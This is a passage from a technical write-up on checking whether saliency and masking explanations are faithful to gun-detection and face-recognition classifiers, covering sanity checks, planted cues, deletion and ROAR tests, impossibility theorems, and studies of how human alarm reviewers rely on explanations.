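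This *inpainting game* has 3,648 sets of pictures based on 95 people. Williford and colleagues used it to compare five explanation methods on three face-recognition networks, and report that DISE and another of their new methods did much better than the other three. All five need access to the network's internals.

A known answer makes the game a better test than judging maps by eye, but the task differs from investigating a false match. The game is to find what separates a person from an edited near-copy. In a false match, the probe and the stored picture show two different people whom the system scored as too similar, and the watchlist may contain no picture of the person in the probe. Real lookalikes differ slightly all over the face, so the right answer need not be a single region.

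*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) also notes that building the game required editing thousands of pictures, and describes an easier "hiding game" that uses ordinary face pictures. The hiding game first covers the pixels that the explanation ranks as least important. If the explanation is good, the system should still recognise the face when much of it is covered.

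*FAME* (2026) uses one method to explain existing networks for both image classification and face recognition. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) instead builds a more explainable network, which compares faces through small patches, some only 28 by 28 pixels, so each contribution to the score has a location in the image. The paper compares its explanations with those of xFace, a masking method that needs 2,260 runs of the network to produce one map. xFace came closest to the patch-based network's results, but in some cases scored no better than chance when the researchers removed or restored pixels in the order xFace gave. The patch-based network can explain only its own matches, not an alarm from a different vendor's system.

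Its examples mask the regions that the explanation marks as most important when the two pictures show different people, and the least important regions when they show the same person. An investigator of a suspected false match can mask the marked regions, then mask everything else in the same pair instead, to check whether the marked regions form a reversing set, a sufficient set or both.

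## Testing whether the explanation is true of the classifier

The investigator's explanation of the invented frame is that the gun detector relied on the held object and the hand, and that either was enough to keep the alarm on. The scores behind it aren't in doubt, because she can rerun any of them. But the explanation goes beyond the scores and could still be an artefact of the grey fill, the outlines she drew or the exact position of the frame. She can check for these with more runs of the same detector. Two further checks, randomising the detector's weights and planting a known cause in its training pictures, require the vendor's help or a second detector that she trains herself.

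### Other fills and other outlines

The explanation is based on five runs: masking the object, masking the hand, masking both, leaving only the object visible, and leaving only the hand visible. Repeating them with four fills and three sets of outlines takes 60 runs, or at most a few seconds of computing.

The results closest to the threshold are the most likely to change with a different fill. With grey everywhere else, the hand alone scored 0.81, which is 0.01 above the threshold. If it scores 0.74 when the empty frame replaces the grey, the hand was enough to raise the alarm only on a grey background, and she should withdraw the claim of overdetermination.

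Changing the outlines can expose a different mistake. Suppose she widens the object's outline by five pixels and the score with the object masked falls from 0.84 to 0.62. The original outline must have left something important visible, perhaps a rim of foil or a fingertip. Masking the object alone may be enough to stop the alarm after all.

Some disagreement between fills is normal because of missingness bias. She can report how many of the 12 combinations of fill and outline support each claim.

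### Random regions of the same size

Greying out the object and the hand stopped the alarm, but any grey patch of that size might have done the same. To check, she moves the same mask to 99 random positions that don't touch either region and runs the detector each time. If the object and the hand mattered no more than anywhere else, masking them would have a 1 in 100 chance of giving the lowest of the 100 scores. If 20 of the random patches also stop the alarm, the detector is reacting to grey patches in general and the explanation fails. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev used random removals of matching size for the same purpose.

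Most randomly placed masks will land on wall or pavement, which makes the test easy to pass. A harder test is to mask other things a gun detector might respond to, such as a second student's hand and phone.

She should also test the sufficient sets against random patches, leaving one patch visible at a time and greying out everything else. If ten of 50 patches of bare fence score above 0.80, the hand's score of 0.81 is no evidence that the hand alone was enough.

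### A small shift, and the next frame

Moving the whole frame by a few pixels changes nothing a person would care about, so it shouldn't change the explanation. Shifting the frame by up to four pixels left or right and up to four up or down gives 9 × 9 = 81 versions, including the unshifted one. The mask has to move with the picture. The shift should be measured in pixels of the resized image that the detector receives, because three pixels in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame become one when the software resizes the frame to a width of 640.

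Suppose the score with the object masked ranges from 0.77 to 0.87 across the 81 versions and falls below the threshold of 0.80 in 18 of them. The claim that masking the object doesn't stop the alarm is then true for only 63 versions. If the score for the unmasked frame also drops below 0.80 in some versions, the alarm depended partly on where the object fell on the pixel grid, which a list of regions wouldn't show.

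Explaining the next frame from the camera is another useful test, but a change in the explanation is harder to interpret. The student may have turned his wrist between the two frames, in which case both explanations could be right.

### Randomising the weights

A heat map can look convincing even if it depends mostly on the picture and hardly at all on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by destroying what a network had learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting from the output, and compared the new heat maps with the originals at each step.

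Guided Backpropagation traces a class's output back to the pixels, discarding negative contributions. Its maps didn't change even when every weight in the classifier was random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced strikingly similar images. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change when the weights were randomized, as they should.

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, was harder to judge. The signs of its values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. But the outline of the bird in the picture stayed visible for several steps, so someone judging by eye could have missed the change.

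In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels of more than 95 percent of their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

They didn't test any masking methods. An occlusion map is less likely to fail in this way because each of its values is a difference between two of the classifier's scores. LIME is more likely to, because its superpixels follow edges in the picture whatever the classifier does, so even random weights would produce neat outlines. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) completely randomised a small network and reports that the maps from every method it compared broke down.

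For the invented frame, the vendor would randomise the detector's weights and repeat the masking runs. A randomised detector will probably raise no alarm, so the vendor has to compare how the regions rank. If the object and the hand keep ranking highest, that casts doubt on the explanation. With four regions, those two would take the top two places one time in six if every order were equally likely, so the vendor should try several sets of random weights.

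*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of this test depends on the pictures. Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks built so that each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, maps from a trained and a random network may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight.

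*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied the test to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer. Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map that changed arbitrarily with the weights would also pass.

### Planting a known cause

An investigator can't tell whether an explanation is right without knowing what caused the alarm. She can solve this by planting a cause, as in the blue-dot experiment with D-RISE. For example, she could train a second gun detector on pictures in which every gun comes with a small white sticker in one corner. The sticker is a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the label in the training pictures but has no real connection with it.

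She then has to confirm that the detector learned the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this with a *spurious score* in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. For the sticker, this would be the share of pictures not classified as "gun" that become "gun" when someone adds the sticker. They treated a classifier as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

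Next she runs her masking procedure on pictures that raise an alarm only because of the sticker, and counts how often it identifies the sticker as the cause. She repeats this on stickered pictures with an ordinary detector that stickers don't affect. If the procedure identifies the sticker in 92 of 100 cases with the first detector and 3 of 100 with the second, it works for this kind of cause. If the counts are 92 and 40, it often attributes alarms to stickers that had no effect.

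To test whether the procedure detects overdetermination, where either of two regions would be enough to trigger the alarm, she could train the classifier on gun pictures that each contain one of two different stickers, then test the procedure on pictures that contain both. Masking one region at a time should miss both stickers, while masking pairs of regions should find them.

These tests run the procedure on a different detector from the one that raised the alarm. A sticker is also easier to identify as the cause of an alarm than the angle of a wrist, so a method that fails with stickers deserves little trust, but one that succeeds may still fail on real footage.

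### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used planted cues to test whether explanations would reveal a problem that the user wasn't already looking for. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each case, the pictures in one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They tested four kinds of gradient-based heat map, lists of influential training pictures, and a method called TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", which the user defines with example pictures.

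They scored each heat map by its visual similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. For the hand X-rays, maps of plain gradients scored 0.65 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. For dogs, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the maps resembled the ideal slightly more when the classifier was ignoring the tag. A bright tag on such a map is therefore poor evidence that the classifier used it. When the cue was a blurred background, all the heat maps showed it poorly.

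In the second part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Cue-reliant classifier, no warning | Cue-reliant classifier, warning |
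|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw an explanation but had no warning rated the cue-reliant classifier 3 instead of 4, so the explanations may have raised some doubts. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training pictures also gave the normal classifier a 3. The only people who typically rejected the cue-reliant classifier had both TCAV and a warning that had already told them what to suspect.

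*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation, and argues in its subtitle that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

Someone explaining an alarm can use masking, which the participants in the 2022 study didn't have. By masking every region of the frame, she may find a visible cue that caused the alarm even if nobody suspected it. This doesn't work for a cue that isn't confined to a region, such as the camera's colour cast, the sharpness of the picture or the compression of the video. She has to think of these cues herself and test each one by changing the whole frame.

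The researchers established which classifiers relied on the tag by adding it to pictures and checking whether the decision changed, which is the same kind of test as masking. They used heat maps only afterwards, to see whether the maps matched the results.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Papers that introduce explanation methods often support them with a *deletion curve*. Researchers rank the parts of a picture from most to least important according to the explanation, remove them in that order, and plot the classifier's score after each removal. If the explanation is good, the score should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An *insertion curve* starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the parts in the same order. The score should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

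If s₀, s₁, …, sₙ are the scores after 0, 1, …, n steps, the area is

(½s₀ + s₁ + … + sₙ₋₁ + ½sₙ) / n.

The next table includes three new scores: 0.20 with only the rest of the scene (D) visible, 0.90 with only the object (A) and hand (B) visible, and 0.05 for a completely grey frame. Region C is the glare on the fence. Researchers usually remove an equal share of pixels at each step, but here each step removes one whole region.

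| Curve | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, order A, B, C, D | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Deletion, order A, C, B, D | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Insertion, order A, B, C, D | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The ranking that puts the hand ahead of the glare correctly scores better on the deletion curve. But the area under the curve doesn't show that the alarm stopped at the second step, or that the object and the hand were each enough on their own to trigger it. Putting the hand first and the object second also gives an area of 0.47.

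These curves have the same weakness as the masks they are meant to test, because each point is the score of a masked picture. With the black fill, masking the object and the hand left the score at 0.88. Changing only that point raises the area under the first curve from 0.47 to 0.60, which is worse than the 0.59 that the poorer ranking got with grey. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that the output in such tests may change just because the network was not trained on pictures like these. A method that happens to pick regions whose removal disrupts the classifier's output would score well even if the classifier had not relied on those regions.

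### ROAR: retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, responded by training new networks on the damaged pictures, so that the damage is no longer unusual. Their test is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour.
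3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

If the method found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues also ran the procedure with random rankings and with an edge filter, neither of which depends on a classifier.

The random ranking showed how strongly image damage alone can distort the results. A network trained on normal ImageNet pictures was right 76.68 percent of the time. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53 percent. The altered pictures still held most of the information, and the original network had failed because it had not been trained on pictures like them.

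Another test used a small artificial dataset in which only four of 16 numbers carried information about the answer. Without retraining, removing the numbers in the worst possible order lowered accuracy fairly quickly, so a completely wrong ranking looked useful. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75 percent of the numbers were gone and only the informative ones were left.

On three large photo datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of a picture, did much better than random.

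Hooker and colleagues didn't test masking methods, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* later used ROAR on small images to test extremal perturbations, the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues, which were among the best methods. Smoothing another method's map made it perform about as well, so part of the masks' advantage may have come from smoothness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR.

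ROAR can also miss redundant evidence. If two regions carry the same information, as the object and the hand do in the invented frame, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. The retrained network may also rely on pixels the original ignored, so ROAR measures which pixels are informative rather than which a deployed detector used.

### ROAD and F-Fidelity

Retraining can introduce a different error. If an explanation marks a bird exactly, replacing the marked pixels with one colour leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise birds from the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tested this by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. The masks carried almost as much information about the class as the masked pictures did. An accurate explanation could therefore score poorly because the network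 could still identify the class from the outline of the removed region.

Its alternative, ROAD, skips the retraining and makes the hole harder to see. It fills each missing pixel with a combination of neighbouring values plus a little noise. If the surrounding pixels average 110, for example, the missing one might become 112. This resembles blurring, so it should work best on small or scattered gaps. A hole the size of a hand would probably become a smooth patch, which the detector might still treat as unusual. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the blurriness bias in ROAD too.

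*F-Fidelity* (2024) briefly continues the classifier's training (fine-tuning) on pictures with random parts missing. These parts don't depend on any explanation, so the classifier can't learn the answer from their outline. The test then removes only limited random portions of the region that an explanation marks, so the pictures stay similar to those used in fine-tuning.

The F-Fidelity paper tests its measure by making an explanation method worse in controlled steps, adding random changes so that the correct ranking of the versions is known in advance. It reports that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking more consistently than existing measures on images, text and time series. An investigator can test her own checks in a similar way by deliberately making her explanation worse, for instance by swapping the hand with the glare, and seeing whether the checks detect the change.

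Fine-tuning also changes the classifier, though less than retraining does. All three tests are better for choosing an explanation method than for confirming the cause of one alarm, because a method that scores well on average can still be wrong about a particular frame.

### What the impossibility results cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can be no better than guessing at certain questions. Their result covers methods that give each feature a number and satisfy two conditions. A *complete* method gives numbers that add up to the difference between the score for the input and the average score for a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline:

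φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

Here, a method is *linear* if, whenever the classifier adds up a separate effect for each feature, the method gives each feature the number it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

An example with one feature shows the problem. Let b be the brightness of the packet, with b = 0 in the baseline and b = 1 in the alarm frame. Suppose classifier A's score rises steadily from 0.20 at b = 0 to 0.90 at b = 1, while classifier B's rises from 0.20 at b = 0 to 0.97 at b = 0.9, then falls to 0.90 at b = 1. Completeness requires the method to give brightness the value 0.70 for both. Yet dimming the packet slightly from its brightness in the alarm frame would lower A's score and raise B's.

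The general theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, with part of the baseline lying outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible classifiers includes ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption.

Under these assumptions, anyone who uses only the method's numbers to decide how the classifier behaves near the input faces the limit

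specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity here is a rule's chance of flagging a classifier that has the behaviour, and specificity is its chance of clearing one that doesn't, each measured on the classifier for which that chance is lowest. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit of 1 on their sum. If a rule has at least a 90 percent chance of flagging every classifier that depends on a feature, it must also have at least a 90 percent chance of flagging some classifier that ignores the feature.

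This is a worst case, and real classifiers could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested five methods on small networks, using five tabular datasets and three sets of small images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in nearly every experiment. On the images, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better. But the image tests were about changing individual pixels by up to 10 percent of their range, and their version of LIME used random noise instead of masking superpixels. The image results therefore provide little evidence about masking a whole hand.

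The mistake they describe occurs in practice. They cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Under the theorem, that conclusion requires further assumptions.

Masking regions separately falls outside the theorem because it isn't complete. In the invented frame, the four separate drops in score add up to 0.13, while the difference in score between the frame and a fully grey one is 0.86. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make masking reliable for every purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues say nobody has established mathematically when RISE, optimised masks and similar methods can be trusted.

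They do prove a guarantee for testing a change directly. Suppose the score can't change by more than L for each unit of change in a feature, and the question is whether any change of up to δ moves the score by at least ε. Trying n random changes never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92 percent chance. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features. Ten pixels together need an estimated 20,000 runs for a chance above 90 percent.

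That guarantee covers every change within a range, but the investigator can also ask about a single edit. When she covered the object and the hand with pixels from the empty frame, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.12. She needs no theorem or summary of the classifier to say that this edit stops the alarm, because she ran the classifier on the edited frame. She would need a separate run to find out what happens with a dimmer packet, half a packet or tomorrow's footage.

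*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each classifier, stable across equally good classifiers, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The proof assumes only that equally good classifiers can rely on correlated features to different degrees. Hands and held objects nearly always appear together, so a retrained gun detector could rely more on the hand and less on the object and be just as accurate. The result matters for general claims about what gun detectors respond to, but an explanation of one alarm concerns only the detector that raised it.

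Developers can build classifiers that give misleading explanations when someone perturbs their inputs, so an auditor needs access to the deployed model.

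## What explanations do for the people who review alarms

An investigator wants to know why the detector raised an alarm, but the monitor who receives the alert has to decide whether the object is a gun, usually before anyone has masked any part of the image. A faithful explanation may not help with that decision, because a heat map can correctly show which region the detector depended on even when the detector is wrong about what is there.

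Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown* describes an alarm of this kind at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo. The school's gun-detection software, made by the Pennsylvania company ZeroEyes, flagged a student carrying a clarinet. ZeroEyes' analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone alerts the school or the police. They apparently missed the mistake too, and the school went into a code red lockdown. The principal later asked parents to speak to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which suggests she thought the way the student held the clarinet had contributed to the alarm. A heat map would probably have highlighted the clarinet and the student's hands, where the analyst was presumably already looking.

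### Heat maps and similar pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 members of the public a task much like a monitor's. Each person saw a photograph, the label that a classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. The other groups each saw one of these as well:

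- a Grad-CAM heat map
- a map made with extremal perturbations, the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues
- the three most similar training pictures with the same label
- a map of the most eye-catching object, made by a separate network that ignores the classifier

Each participant judged 30 pictures, either from ImageNet, which has many everyday objects, or of dog breeds only. The table shows how often they judged the label correctly, excluding pictures that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier.

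| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet, classifier right | ImageNet, classifier wrong | Dogs, classifier right | Dogs, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbations | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Similar pictures | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |
| Eye-catching object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |

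On ImageNet, similar pictures helped slightly whether the classifier was right or wrong. On dogs, people who saw similar pictures or extremal perturbations were more willing to accept any label. They did better when the classifier was right but caught only about a third of its mistakes, compared with 42 percent for people who saw no explanation. With the altered pictures included, both groups were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the label and confidence.

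The group that caught the most mistakes on dog images saw a heat map with no connection to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues think the map's poor quality led people to reject more labels. An explanation can therefore help reviewers catch errors even when it isn't faithful to the classifier. The overlap between a heat map and the object, which is used as a benchmark score, also correlated only weakly (at most 0.22) with how often people judged the label correctly.

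Whether greater acceptance is harmful depends on how often the system is right. The classifier was right about most pictures in the full dog collection, so the researchers estimated that people shown similar pictures would reach 82.9 percent accuracy on that collection, compared with 76.5 percent for people shown only the confidence score. Most gun alarms, however, are false. Suppose ten of 1,000 alarms are real, and monitors behave as these participants did with dogs. If they saw only the score, they would forward 577 of the 990 false alarms. With extremal perturbations, they would forward 668 and recognise an average of 0.4 more of the ten real guns. Trained monitors should reject far more false alarms, but any explanation that makes them more willing to agree with the system will do more harm when most alarms are false.

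### Showing which parts match

Similar pictures may work better when the reviewer can see which parts the classifier compared. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested this with 709 people and the same yes-or-no task. One classifier gave only a label and its confidence. Another labelled each photograph by its most similar training pictures and showed up to five of them. A third compared small patches of the pictures and drew boxes around the five pairs of patches it had used.

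The results for photographs of birds were:

| Explanation | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Similar pictures | about 96% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Similar pictures with matched patches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

The "about 96%" follows from the other two figures in its row, since half of the test pictures had wrong labels. Each group judged a different classifier's decisions on different pictures, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. The researchers also tested the third classifier's pictures with the boxes hidden, and overall accuracy was only 65.7 percent. That comparison is better evidence that the boxes helped. The boxes didn't help significantly on ImageNet, where the group with no explanation did best, at 81.6 percent.

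Similar pictures can mislead reviewers because a search finds pictures that resemble the input even when the predicted label is wrong. In both studies, participants saw only pictures that shared the predicted label. For a gun alarm, that would mean showing the reviewer five past pictures of guns. The nearest frames that scored below the threshold, or the nearest confirmed false alarms, would give the reviewer some evidence against the alarm. Neither study tested showing such frames, and doing so would be a more useful experiment for security than another comparison of heat maps.

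### Explanations of wrong answers can be convincing

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each to measure how convincing explanations are. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, without the name of the species, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. Participants did somewhat better with three classifiers designed to be interpretable, but still believed 53.6 to 62.8 percent of the wrong predictions.

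In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the classifier's first choice was right, but only 26.4 percent of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. If these results apply to security, showing a heat map for "gun" next to one for "phone" would barely help a reviewer recognise a mistake.

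These studies had no group without explanations, because people shown a photograph with no label and no explanation would have had nothing to judge. So the studies don't establish that the explanations made anyone worse at spotting mistakes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE for asking people to give fine-grained ratings to vague ideas, and for presenting some explanations differently from how the classifier uses them. The second criticism concerns classifiers that compare a picture with stored patches, so it doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

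*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's wrong answer without checking it. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) calls it the most common problem in studies of AI-assisted decisions, and reports mixed results on whether explanations help clinicians. Some researchers think that the mere presence of an explanation leads people to trust the system. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) contrasts this view with five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In their studies, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people used explanations more when they earned more for accurate answers.

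If explanations create trust just by being there, a monitoring centre should keep them off the alert screen. If the problem is the effort of checking them, the centre should show only those that a monitor can check at a glance. The dog and bird results fit the effort view fairly well. Almost anyone can see that a highlighted ladle isn't a parrot, but a map over a terrier's whole body gives a layperson nothing to check. A gun is a familiar object, but a monitor looking at a small, blurred image of one may be no better able to check the explanation than a layperson judging terriers.

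### Studies of face matching and baggage screening

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of heat maps or similar past cases with the staff who monitor gun alarms. The most relevant recent experiments are on face matching. They show how well people correct a security system's mistakes, but they don't test explanations.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants decided whether it had shown one person or two, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. Its help raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, but they would have done better by copying its answers.

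Participants sometimes overruled the system when it was right and followed it when it was wrong. In 774 trials where the system was wrong, they switched from a correct answer to its wrong one 138 times. They did so in 33 percent of the trials where their first answer was a guess and in 7 percent of those where they felt certain. Asking monitors to record their own answer first may still be a good idea, but it didn't prevent over-reliance in this experiment. With less viewing time, people changed their answers more often but weren't significantly more likely to adopt the system's errors. Each person saw only six errors, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of viewing time on over-reliance.

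In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained people to compare pairs of faces without telling them what any algorithm had decided. Many of the pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial face-recognition algorithms had wrongly matched. The researchers grouped these false matches by how strict a threshold they would have passed. Reviewers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches in the least strict group and 21 percent in the strictest. The researchers write in one sentence that the detection rate fell by more than half, but their figures show a fall from 91.5 to 79 percent.

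To check whether the reviewers were simply readier to answer "same person", Edakoth and colleagues used

d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted),

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. People who can't tell the two kinds of pair apart score 0, however often they answer "same". The reviewers accepted 67 percent of true matches, which gives a d′ of 1.81 for the least strict group and 1.24 for the strictest. The false matches that pass a strict threshold really are harder to recognise.

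Reviewers do worse on each pair when the threshold is higher, but that isn't a reason to lower it, because far fewer mistakes get through overall. If a system compares a million pairs of different people, a threshold that lets through one pair in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5 percent of them pass on 85. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers who accept 21 percent of those pass on about two. The real numbers should be even lower, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the highest-scoring pairs in each group.

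How well people spotted false matches also depended on the algorithm that made them. In the strictest group, d′ was 1.44 for one algorithm's false matches and 1.06 for another's, although all four algorithms were similarly accurate. A police force that buys the most accurate system could therefore get errors that its staff find harder to catch. Operational results could be worse than these, because the pictures were clear and passport-style, and nine of the 12 pairs each person saw showed different people, which may have encouraged the answer "different".

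Experience doesn't reliably help reviewers. White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on lists of possible matches from a system that screens passport applications in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Participants were wrong more than half the time when looking for adults, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. However, Hua and colleagues note that facial examiners, who are specialists with extensive training, reliably outperform novices.

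Airport baggage screeners may be the closest counterpart to people who monitor gun alarms. They decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Some now receive automated alerts about possible explosives. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that despite plentiful research on screening, few studies had examined this kind of automated help. An alert that marks part of a bag already highlights a region, so airports could test other explanations in the same way, by adding known threats and known false alerts to ordinary shifts.

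### From bird photographs to gun alarms

The tendency to accept wrong answers is the finding most likely to carry over to alarm review. It appears in tasks with dogs and birds, and in face matching, where *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* summarises earlier studies in which people followed the system's decision even when it was wrong. The percentages probably won't carry over, because the tasks differ in several ways.

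Laypeople know much more about guns than about flycatchers, so ImageNet is the better comparison in that respect. But the pictures in these studies were mostly clear and well framed, whereas an object on a security camera may be only 40 pixels wide. At that size, a monitor may recognise a held object mainly by how someone is holding it, and the same cue could have misled the detector.

Mistakes can also have more serious consequences for monitors than for participants in the bird study, who lost nothing by rejecting a correct label. A monitor who rejects an alarm about a real gun may contribute to someone's death. Monitors may therefore accept doubtful alarms on purpose, and an explanation that adds a little confidence could lead more of them to call the police. But a monitor who has seen thousands of false alarms may reject alarms out of habit, and an explanation might then help by drawing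 attention to a small object. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is far from real uses and recommend testing explanations with the people who would use them.

### Seconds or hours

How long reviewers can spend on each alert depends partly on how many arrive. Transport for London tested AI on the cameras at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI surveillance cameras keep getting it wrong*, the system produced more than 44,000 alerts, and staff received over 19,000 of them in real time. Children who followed their parents through the ticket barriers set off fare-dodging alerts, and the software had trouble telling folding bicycles from ordinary ones.

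The article also describes nearly half of the alerts as false or misdirected, but it cites no Transport for London document for that share. The figure could be a confusion with the share of alerts that staff received in real time, which was 43 percent (19,000 of 44,000). The volume is more useful here than the disputed error rate. Over a full year, 19,000 alerts is about 52 a day, or one every 23 minutes if the station is open for 20 hours a day. One station's staff could spend a minute or two on each. A centre monitoring 270 such stations would receive about 14,000 a day, or nearly 12 a minute.

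The next table estimates the computing time for each method at 14 milliseconds per run, the speed of YOLOv3 in the D-RISE experiments.

| Method | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of four outlined regions | 15 | 0.2 seconds |
| Combinatorial testing, average per picture | 25 | 0.4 seconds |
| Sliding window | 361 | 5 seconds |
| LIME | 1,000 | 14 seconds |
| xFace map for a pair of faces | 2,260 | 32 seconds |
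| D-RISE | 5,000 | 70 seconds |
| Every set of up to four out of 50 segments | 251,175 | 59 minutes |

The xFace figure comes from *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, and a face-recognition network would run at a different speed. Only the first three methods are fast enough for a decision within seconds, and the first also needs someone to outline the regions. Software could outline them instead, using the detector's box as one region and a guess at the hand's position as another, but a monitor has no time to correct a bad outline.

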